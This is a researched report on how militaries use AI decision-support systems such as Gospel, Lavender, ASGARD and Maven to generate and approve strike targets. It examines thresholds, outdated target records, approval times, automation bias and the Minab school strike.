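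The Post's sources describe a similar sequence, in which an analyst vets the recommendation and a senior officer adds it to the target bank. They say that early in the war, when about 300 soldiers staffed the operation around the clock, vetting a recommendation from Gospel or from Lavender, its counterpart for people, took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. An analyst could properly investigate a recommendation in five hours, but would barely have time to open the intelligence behind it in three minutes.

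According to the investigation in the NZ Herald, analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. The American NGA, by contrast, labels its machine-generated products. Such a label would have been useful in Israel, because internal audits had found that some of the Arabic-language software missed important slang and that one program was less accurate than a human officer. For example, Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell which meaning they intended.

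Sylvia doubted the early press reports about Gospel. To produce a finished target, the software would have to process data in many formats, assess the reliability of each item, combine it with old records and estimate the civilian harm. Sylvia thought it more likely that the software pointed to areas of interest and people created the targets, which is close to the IDF's description. If several analysts cross-checked every suggestion, as a cautious commander would want, the army would lose some of the time the software had saved. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics cited in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), likewise call the tools only "a very preliminary" part of the process.

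### Lavender, for people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gave the first public account of the system that lists people as targets. It draws on interviews that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, held with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Its developers supplied data on known members, and the software identified what those people had in common. A book that Sariel wrote under a pen name lists features such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

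Computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning (Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*). The training data labels confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and leaves everyone else unlabeled. Because it includes no confirmed civilians, developers cannot tell from this data alone how often the model would wrongly flag one.

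The confirmed examples used to train the model may also have been unreliable. One source who worked with the training team said the examples included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A model trained on such examples will tend to flag other civil defence workers as suspicious.

Next, someone had to choose a threshold, the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the system flagged 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that this number changed with the threshold, and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold".

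About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and judged 90 percent of the flags correct. According to the sources, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, because the groups' military wings have no women. A strike was then allowed, subject to a check of the expected civilian harm.

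A Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald reports that the army used to require two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at times the target only had to be male. The investigation strengthens Abraham's account, though both outlets relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people.

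The testimony is not entirely consistent. One officer Abraham interviewed said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, before or around the time the army reportedly approved automatic use of the lists. Another said that the tracking list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later. The officers may have served in different units and remember different periods. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people flagged at the peak, not the number attacked, and B. spoke of killing "thousands".

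The 90 percent figure is the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged, at the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. A 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people, but there would be more if officers later lowered the threshold. It is unclear what counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but says that the other 10 percent were not in its military wing. Flagging a police officer employed by Hamas would be correct under the first standard but a mistake under the second.

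The IDF denies most of this. In a statement published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. In its longer account, the IDF adds that no analyst may treat a person as a target just because he is in the database. As with Gospel, an analyst must examine the evidence and an intelligence officer must approve the result.

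Abraham's sources say that the army itself authorised the shortcut, which directly contradicts the IDF's account of its rules. Both accounts could be true if soldiers had ignored this procedure without authorisation. Outsiders cannot resolve the contradiction without access to the orders and the software.

A 2023 lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant, even if the system it described was not Lavender. The commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified as Colonel Yoav, spoke about a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The army first used it in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions.

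Sylvia took the reports more seriously after the Lavender investigation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which he wrote nearly nine months into the war, still says that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. But he now thought the number of strikes made it less likely that people had created, or at least thoroughly analysed, every target. Doubts about how well the software works are not very reassuring, because a crude program does more damage than a good one if soldiers trust both equally.

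Some of the officers defended Lavender, including B., who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Human judgement could also be crude. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises testimony that Haaretz published in October 2026, including a veteran's account that reservists in the targeting directorate with no intelligence background marked people as targets for displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook. A model that weighs hundreds of features might well do better than those reservists, but that is a very low standard.

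### What a threshold decides

An invented example shows how much the threshold affects whom a program flags. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and a program scores everyone. With a strict threshold, it correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 970,000 people. With a looser one, it correctly flags 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others.

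| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Other people flagged | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Total flagged | 36,700 | 57,600 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 74% | 49% |

Even under the strict threshold, about a quarter of the flags are wrong, because non-fighters outnumber fighters by more than 32 to one. If the program still flagged 27,000 fighters, it could wrongly flag only about three in every thousand non-fighters for 90 percent of its flags to be correct.

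The looser threshold adds 20,900 names to the list, of which only 1,500 are fighters. That is about 13 non-fighters for each additional fighter. An officer who needs more targets by the evening would see a longer list, with nothing to show that the new names are much less reliable than the old ones.

Checking that each target is male would help only a little. If half of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged under the strict threshold were women, the check would remove them but leave 4,850 wrongly flagged men. To clear those men, an analyst would need evidence that the score had not already used, such as a reliable report of what each man does.

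Choosing the threshold is therefore a decision about how much to delegate. If analysts investigate every flagged person from scratch, the threshold mainly sets their workload. If they accept the list after a token check, whoever lowers the threshold has in effect nominated 20,900 people without reading their files. The machine then carries out the whole nomination step, even though its calculation is the same in both cases.

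NATO also decides cases in advance, using a table for time-sensitive targets, but senior people approve the table's rows and each row specifies who may authorise a strike. B. told +972 Magazine that Lavender's threshold changed with the daily demand for targets. Another officer told the magazine that he had, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the pace of attacks had slowed. He later considered this a serious decision and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

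### When a stored target goes out of date

Suppose analysts add a shed containing a launcher to the target bank in March and assign a munition to it. By September the launcher is gone, and a family that lost its home is living in the shed. The file was correct when the analysts wrote it, but a strike would now kill the family.

An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when the IDF checked its information after strikes in Gaza that killed civilians, it often found that Hamas had once used the building but had left, and that families had moved in. The IDF revalidated its targets periodically, but not often enough. The same failure may explain why a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

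Revalidation means validating a target again with new evidence. For the shed, an analyst would need a recent image or report to establish how the building is used now and whether anyone lives there. If people have moved into the area, the collateral damage estimate is out of date and the assigned munition may be too large. Running the old records through the software again would not help, because the result would be much the same as in March.

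People are harder to keep track of than buildings. Someone has to confirm that a man still belongs to the group, that the phone is still his and that he is at the location on file. Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, sometimes giving them to a friend or a wife. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had passed to a son, an older brother or another man. On several occasions, strikes destroyed houses when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. After most of the population had fled, records linking people to their homes became much less useful. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

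Faster target generation makes this problem worse unless the army also does more checking. If a bank holds 10,000 targets and a proper recheck takes an hour, rechecking them all once a month takes 10,000 hours. If software adds 100 targets a day, the monthly workload grows by about 3,000 hours every month until the army strikes or deletes some of them. Software can flag visible changes, such as washing lines on a roof that used to be bare, but it will miss changes that leave no trace in the data.

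Without feedback on the results of the army's strikes, its models would keep making the same mistakes. In a later commentary for RUSI, Sylvia found no sign that the IDF was feeding those results back into the models, and cited +972's claim that it had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants.

### The same methods in Lebanon

Israel has also used inference against Hezbollah. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) reports that Israel's system in Lebanon combines data from smartphones, cameras, Wi-Fi signals, drones, government databases and social media. Mounir Shehadeh, a retired Lebanese general, said Israel had been able to read much of Lebanon's data for two decades, including phone subscriber and vehicle registration records. Software can use this data to compare a person's movements with those of known threats and to look for departures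 from the person's routine.

In February 2026 Israel killed Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village, Talloosah. His family said he was a former fighter who now had an administrative role. Israel acknowledged the strike and said he worked on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. His village supported Hezbollah, and one of his sons had died as a Hezbollah fighter. Either fact could have raised his score, but it is unclear why Israel targeted him or how large a part software played.

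An Israeli officer phoned Turmus before the strike and addressed him by name, so it seems nobody mistook him for someone else. The dispute is about whether a man with his role was a legitimate target, which more accurate data about his phone would not resolve. Vasja Badalic, a criminologist, told the newspaper that relatives, propagandists and people who handle money can have communication patterns similar to those of combatants. Software trained on such patterns may flag all of them, so someone has to decide which kinds of involvement make a person a target before its scores can be meaningful.

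According to Shehadeh, Hezbollah has adapted by fighting in smaller, decentralised units and using more secure communications. The software therefore loses some of its best data on actual fighters, while relatives and neighbours who take no such precautions remain as visible as before. If that shifts the scores, a threshold that worked reasonably well one year could produce many more false positives the next.

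### Bina and the move beyond intelligence units

Gospel and Lavender came out of military intelligence. A few months before the 2026 war with Iran, the IDF set up an AI division called Bina. Ynetnews' *The first AI war?* says it brought together most of the military's existing AI units. Bina belongs to a different part of the army, the computer service directorate. The Times of Israel's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* says this directorate builds and maintains the military's computer systems and networks.

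The directorate has given field commanders direct access to some of its tools. One system transcribes the army's own radio traffic in real time and stores it in a searchable database, according to Calcalist. Brigade commanders can query it and often get an answer in seconds, without waiting for a report. The system gives them information about their own forces and does not necessarily generate targets.

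Other parts of the new infrastructure do deal with targets. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *كيف تستغل إسرائيل الذكاء الاصطناعي في العدوان على إيران ولبنان؟* summarises a Haaretz report on what the army calls its operational information and AI factory, which it built during the Gaza war and has since used in Lebanon and Iran. The factory processes video, text and audio. Haaretz's sources said it also handles attack plans and targets, which the IDF had not acknowledged before. Units can build their own applications on it, including programs that break a task into parts and fetch the data themselves. One system, first used in the June 2025 war with Iran, helps commanders plan and coordinate air strikes.

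The analyst's check could become harder to enforce if many units build their own tools. When one intelligence unit runs the software, a single procedure can in principle cover every user, but separate units may each set their own thresholds, and a commander may receive a suggestion that no trained intelligence analyst has examined. The IDF's written rules would still require an analyst and an intelligence officer to approve a target, and Ynetnews reports that the military says senior officers review each one individually.

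By 2026 Israel had a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, which it brought to joint planning with the United States. An unnamed European general told The Economist that Israel had given its decision-support systems more autonomy to generate targets than he would ever have been allowed to give. He did not say which steps he meant, but his view fits the testimony about Lavender, in which the software did most of the nominating and an officer spent 20 seconds on each target.

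## Who approves a target, and how much time they have

The European general compared how much freedom armies give software to generate targets. Armies make a separate decision about who may approve those targets. An army could let a program write the whole target list and still require a general to approve every entry, or have analysts build each target by hand and let a captain order the strike.

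The choice of who approves targets affects how much time they have for each one, and vice versa. If software produces ten times as many targets and the same people approve them, they have a tenth of the time for each. An army that wants to keep the original time per target needs more approvers, and it will mostly find them at lower ranks.

### What sends a decision to a higher rank

NATO wants control over targeting "delegated as low as is reasonably possible". Commanders who hold target engagement authority may hand it to a subordinate if the operation plan permits, after weighing the kind of target, the level of risk, the weapon and the expected harm to civilians. A strike on a "sensitive" target needs approval from NATO's strategic level, a national government, or both. The launcher might count as sensitive if it were parked beside a foreign embassy, though probably not if it were on an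 empty road.

Troops who run into the enemy and have no time for deliberate or dynamic targeting may attack under the rules of engagement alone, without going through this system. NATO calls this combat engagement.

The United States used to set a numerical limit on the expected civilian casualties that a decision-maker could accept in one strike. Adams (2017) describes this limit, called the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". A strike with a higher estimate was not forbidden, but the decision and the responsibility for it went to the highest levels of government. That could take days when the operators had only minutes.

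The cut-off for expected civilian deaths varied between conflicts, and who approved strikes could change during one. In the war against Islamic State, the American-led coalition at first required the head of US Central Command to decide on strikes that might kill civilians. It later let the task force commander or the deputy decide, which a spokesman called an "incremental" change, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. The Pentagon removed the numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports. Commanders may still set limits in their orders for a particular operation, but those orders are usually secret.

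With a cut-off like this, the collateral damage estimate informs the decision and determines who makes it. If the limit is five and staff expect three civilian deaths in the houses near the launcher, the local commander may approve the strike. But if a family of six has moved into a house that the records list as empty, the true figure could be nine. The case should then go to a higher headquarters, where people are best placed to catch the error and might ask for a new image, but the low estimate keeps it with the local commander.

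### What the lawyers do

NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement. Its legal advisers work with the staff who develop targets and support the board that validates those targets. In the American system, too, lawyers advise the commander, who makes the decision. A former American commander told The Economist that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander", and that a lawyer reviewing targets sets out the consequences of a strike but does not forbid it.

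A legal adviser who cannot veto a strike can influence the decision only if the commander listens and there is enough time to review the case. Lawyers can do much of their work in advance by reviewing the rules of engagement and the planned target list. But if a launcher has just appeared on a road, they may have to rely on a brief description from the officer who wants to attack it.

The United States now has fewer people to give such advice. The Economist reports that Defence Secretary Hegseth has fired military lawyers and loosened the rules of engagement. One official said Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by 90 percent. At Central Command, the cuts were deepest among those who helped with planning or worked in the cells that run strikes.

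### What is public about American and Israeli approval

The Economist reports that a person approves each target in both the American and Israeli forces, except in extreme cases, such as when an air-defence system faces a large number of incoming missiles. Neither country appears to have published which ranks approved strikes on Iran, or how many expected civilian deaths would have required higher-level approval.

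The IDF says that an operational commander makes the final decision, but that could mean officers of very different seniority. The officers who told Abraham about Lavender said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 to kill a senior commander. A limit of 15 or 20 would seldom have stopped a strike on an ordinary family home. The army says it weighs the expected harm of each strike individually.

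### Eighty-six seconds

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). One person approving all those targets over 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Four people splitting the targets would have had just under six minutes per target.

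The table repeats this calculation for other rates. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025) recalls that NATO struggled to handle even 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011. The figures of 300 and 3,000 come from a European general who told The Economist that "we" had gone from ten targets a day to 300 and aspired to 3,000. The general may have meant targets that staff produce, not ones they strike. The last column assumes, for illustration only, that a proper review takes 20 minutes.

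| Targets per day | Time for each with one approver | Time for each with four approvers | Approvers needed on duty at all hours for 20-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes | 1 |
| 300 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 19 minutes | 5 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 5 minutes 46 seconds | 14 |
| 3,000 | 29 seconds | 1 minute 55 seconds | 42 |

The figure of 86 seconds overstates the time pressure for targets that staff checked beforehand. The figure of 1,000 measures how fast targets are struck, and they can be approved much earlier. Israel came to the joint planning with thousands of targets already in its target bank, and Central Command typically plans its orders to aircraft two days ahead. A NATO commander can also approve many targets at once, because approving the prioritised list means ordering forces to attack everything on it.

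Even so, the early work before the Iran campaign was hurried. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. Work that took weeks or months in earlier conflicts took days. If we assume five 12-hour days, one approver would have had about three and a half minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and four approvers dividing the list would have had about 14 minutes per target. Both figures are well above 86 seconds, but they leave little time to check whether an old file is still accurate.

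For dynamic targets, the same average understates the time pressure on the approver. If a launcher stops for ten minutes, staff take six to identify it and check its surroundings, and the missile takes three to arrive, the approver has one minute to decide, even if few other targets need approval that day.

Targets also arrive in bunches. Four approvers who each spend five minutes on a target can handle 48 an hour, slightly more than the 42 an hour needed for 1,000 a day. If 60 arrive in one hour, 12 are still waiting when it ends, and the next to arrive will wait 15 minutes, by which time the launcher has left. Approvers who see the queue will be tempted to work faster, even if nobody tells them to.

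### Why British ministers may have to let go

British approval practice developed around small numbers of strikes. Tollast and colleagues explain that each operation has a Targeting and Effects Directive, which defines what forces may target and who can take which decisions. Someone with the right authority must accept any risk to civilians. Only ministers and senior officials can take decisions on the most sensitive targets.

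During the counter-terrorism years, ministers, civil servants and commanders also got used to close involvement in individual sensitive operations. This was mostly manageable when staff planned a strike over weeks or months, but it would not be in a war with Russia. The head of the British Army wants one of its brigades to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army. Tollast and colleagues count at least 40 to 45 potential targets in headquarters alone across such an army's divisional headquarters and support units, and one of these armies recently had 170 drone crews. Many targets would keep moving, and Russia would try to jam the link between the front and London.

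Tollast and colleagues conclude that authority for most strikes, especially on targets of opportunity, will have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. They think the existing delegation procedures are adequate, so the main obstacle is habit. Ministers would have to take the political blame for strikes they knew nothing about, or at least define the limits more precisely in advance. But one defence ministry official pointed out that the results of a strike now appear on social media at once, and people then demand answers from ministers. Ministers may therefore become more cautious just when a war requires them to delegate more.

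The arithmetic is hard to dispute. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for 20 minutes each would require 14 approvers on duty at all times, which means 28 people on 12-hour shifts, and no government could assign that many ministers to the task.

The harder problem is that a junior commander may not know what else a strike would affect. Tollast and colleagues give the example of a mobile-phone mast that enemy drones use but that friendly troops or civilians may also depend on. A captain under drone attack has good reason to destroy the mast and may not know who else needs it. Longer-range weapons make this harder, because brigades can increasingly hit headquarters and supply depots that only divisions and corps used to target. In Ukraine, hunting drone crews has sometimes drawn sensors away from more important targets. If dozens of officers approve strikes separately, the campaign may achieve little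 even when each decision is sensible.

Hart, a retired Royal Air Force air vice-marshal, would delegate further. He proposes a "command rheostat" that would keep approval tightly centralised for targets that might provoke nuclear escalation and loosen it for enemy artillery or missile systems. At the loosest setting, the software would match a weapon to the target and direct the attack, potentially with no person involved, which would make it an autonomous weapon system under this report's definition.

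Hart now advises the software company Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing the article recommends and is a supplier to the British Army's new targeting project. Tollast and colleagues had funding from four defence and technology companies, including Leonardo, another supplier to the project, but they are much more sceptical about automation.

### The Digital Targeting Web and ASGARD

Britain announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025 and pledged more than £1 billion for it the following month. In *Military Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, defence minister Pollard (2025) calls it an "ecosystem" for moving targeting data, not a single piece of equipment or software. It is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. The government promised a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital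 Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, finds strong foundations but gaps in putting the plans into practice.

A briefing from Parliament's science and technology office, POST (2026), describes the web as decision support for human operators and gives two invented examples. In the first, a ship detects drones approaching an island base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. In the second, a radar picks up a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches it to the best weapon nearby. The second example ends before anyone approves a strike, the step that most determines how much is delegated. This may only be because the example is short.

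The Army's part of the web is ASGARD, which is supposed to help soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances. A prototype went to Estonia for a NATO exercise in 2025. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies for four-year contracts, and Computer Weekly reports that their work will focus on the "Decide" stage of "Sense-Decide-Effect". In its published descriptions, the ministry emphasises speed and range but does not say which officer would approve a strike.

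Planners in the ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise have been blunter about automation. Their slides for an industry event in March 2026, quoted by Tollast and colleagues, include the principle "automation by default, human by exception", meaning that software would complete a step unless there was a reason to involve a person. This is unobjectionable for moving data between computers, but if it were applied to approving targets, strikes would go ahead unless somebody intervened.

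The ministry's published position rules that out, though not very clearly. The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out what it wants from industry, includes the principle "Assume automation; prove trust". It also requires humans to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means the humans would assist and the machine would decide, which is an unfortunate mistake in a document for the companies that will build the system. The intended meaning is almost certainly the reverse, because in the accompanying scenario human operators validate the AI's output and make sure it complies with the rules of engagement.

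The ministry's AI policy, JSP 936, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". A general policy has to cover many kinds of system, so Drone Wars UK is too harsh in calling the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness". But the phrase doesn't specify which targets an officer on duty may approve or what they must look at first, and the officer needs to know both. Tollast and colleagues found that people who work in targeting often had no shared understanding of how the web would change their jobs.

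### Whether a legal check can speed up a strike

The same slides state a more disputed principle: "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." Tollast and colleagues think this misunderstands what safeguards are for, and compare it to expecting friction to speed up a moving object. Each legal review or security protocol adds a step, which takes time even when software does it.

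UK Defence Journal printed no reply from the ministry in its coverage of the criticism, so the official position here comes from other statements. Ministry policy leads told Tollast and colleagues that they wanted to increase the speed and capacity of targeting while "maintaining quality". A senior policymaker said that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The Challenge Book requires AI support to stay within the existing legal framework for targeting, and asks for records that let someone audit each decision later. None of these statements suggests that the ministry wants to drop the checks. Some practitioners questioned the need for such rigorous safeguards, arguing that Britain's enemies ignore them.

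Part of the disagreement is about whether the check replaces a slower one or adds a new step. If an officer now phones another headquarters to ask whether a building is on the no-strike list, and the answer takes ten minutes, a program that looks it up in a second makes the strike faster. The same program adds a second if nobody checks now. The Challenge Book calls for "policy-as-code", which means writing rules into software that applies them automatically, and this could save time by replacing slower checks.

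That works for questions with a fixed answer, such as whether the launcher is within 500 metres of a listed hospital, but not for judging whether the likely deaths are excessive for what this strike would achieve, because someone has to think about the particular case. The slides' principle does not distinguish between the two, and the word "must" is worrying because a designer who takes it literally could treat any check that can't go faster as a fault to remove.

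*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. It proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements to reserve for humans, so that designers would know where the software has to stop and wait for a person.

### What happens after the click

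An army also has to decide how much the software does after someone approves a target. Palantir says it leaves that choice to its customers. Rozouvan understood from conversations with the company that some European militaries are further ahead than others in automatically connecting a sensor to a weapon and carrying out a strike.

As the vendor, Palantir benefits if customers with different rules all believe the software will suit them, and perhaps also if they worry their neighbours are ahead. "Further ahead" could mean anything from a successful trial to routine use. The claim that customers can adjust the automation is easier to believe, because the Patriot air defence system has had manual and automatic modes for years.

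The setting matters to the approver because it determines how many people can still stop the strike after approval. Say an officer approves the attack on the launcher, and a school bus pulls up beside it 40 seconds later. If staff pass the order on by hand, several of them might see the bus in time. If the software sends the order straight to an aircraft, only the pilot might see it, and a ground-based weapon that fired automatically would have no pilot. An army that automates this stage could compensate by keeping a camera on the target and assigning someone to abort the strike if necessary, but it would need such a person for every strike, and there may be a thousand strikes in a day.

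## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

Someone assigned to abort the strike on the launcher can save the school bus only by noticing it, and anyone who sees the target file earlier can likewise stop an error only by noticing it. The United States, Israel, the United Kingdom and NATO all say that people decide what to strike, but this protects civilians only if those people reject incorrect targets. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval would be enough.

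Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's errors, but researchers seldom run them on soldiers. Real strikes do involve military personnel, but most of the records are secret.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might accept a program's labelling of a milk lorry as a launcher despite the dairy's name on the side, or overlook a real launcher that the program did not mark.

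For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

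For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and Britain but not Israel. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance on the advice also varied with the difficulty of the task and how competent the researchers had made the adviser sound.

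If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to a new targeting system could do harm by making wary officers overconfident. The study doesn't establish this, because it compared different people and did not train anyone. Its participants also had no commander waiting for an answer and no reason to fear killing the wrong person.

Advice from a language model can mislead trained professionals too. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues published an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, against about 85 percent for the others. Diagnosing patients differs from reviewing targets, but an officer checking a language model's ranking of targets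 also has to judge a fluent written argument against the evidence.

No published experiment seems to compare how personnel from different allied forces review the same AI output. Horowitz and Kahn compared countries, but their participants were members of the public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) also surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, but it asked for their opinions of military AI and did not test their judgement. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Governments therefore have a political reason to promise human control, whether or not human review works well.

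NATO could fairly easily run the missing experiment by giving targeting staff from several countries the same hundred files, ten of them with planted errors, and counting how many errors each group caught. Varying the time limit would also help show how many more errors staff miss when they work faster.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The officials described small failures that added up, with no single catastrophic decision.

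The investigation puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Iranian state television later gave a figure of 168, including 123 children, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Some accounts give more than 170 or nearly 200. The counts of children are close, so the totals differ mostly in the number of adults.

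The two-storey school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

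The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier New York Times report that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. But images that old would date from about 2019 and should have shown the walls and playground that were visible in 2018. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or the school was in them and nobody recognised it. In the second case, a more careful look at the existing file might have saved the children.

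The Pentagon began a formal investigation in March, after an initial internal review found that American forces were probably responsible for the school strike. That finding was first reported on 5 March, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The administration at first publicly tried to blame Iran, although weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. As late as 14 July, President Trump said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

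News reports differ on how close the investigation is to completion. In July, Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed the final phase for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, also drawing on CNN, describes the delayed work as a review of the intelligence. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. They may have meant the inquiry into the strike itself, in which investigators interviewed the service members involved. The intelligence review matters more for explaining why the record stayed wrong for so long.

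In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No final report appears to have come out by the end of November. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but this may achieve little while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on.

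The only published official findings come from outside the United States. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It said this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission and said that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Iran says it has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries.

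### What Maven did and did not do

The Maven Smart System recommended the Minab site for the first day from a set of potential targets. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing target lists, work that includes checking that each target serves the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

It is unclear whether an algorithm ranked the site or a person selected it, and whether a language model processed any of the file. The record was already wrong when it entered Maven, and nothing published so far suggests that computer vision mistook the school for a military building.

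The officials still blamed overreliance on AI, but for a different reason. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though the officials didn't know why. If those staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the file was sound, they made an error of omission much like that of Skitka's students. Unlike the students' aid, which was designed to give warnings, Maven may not have had a working warning function.

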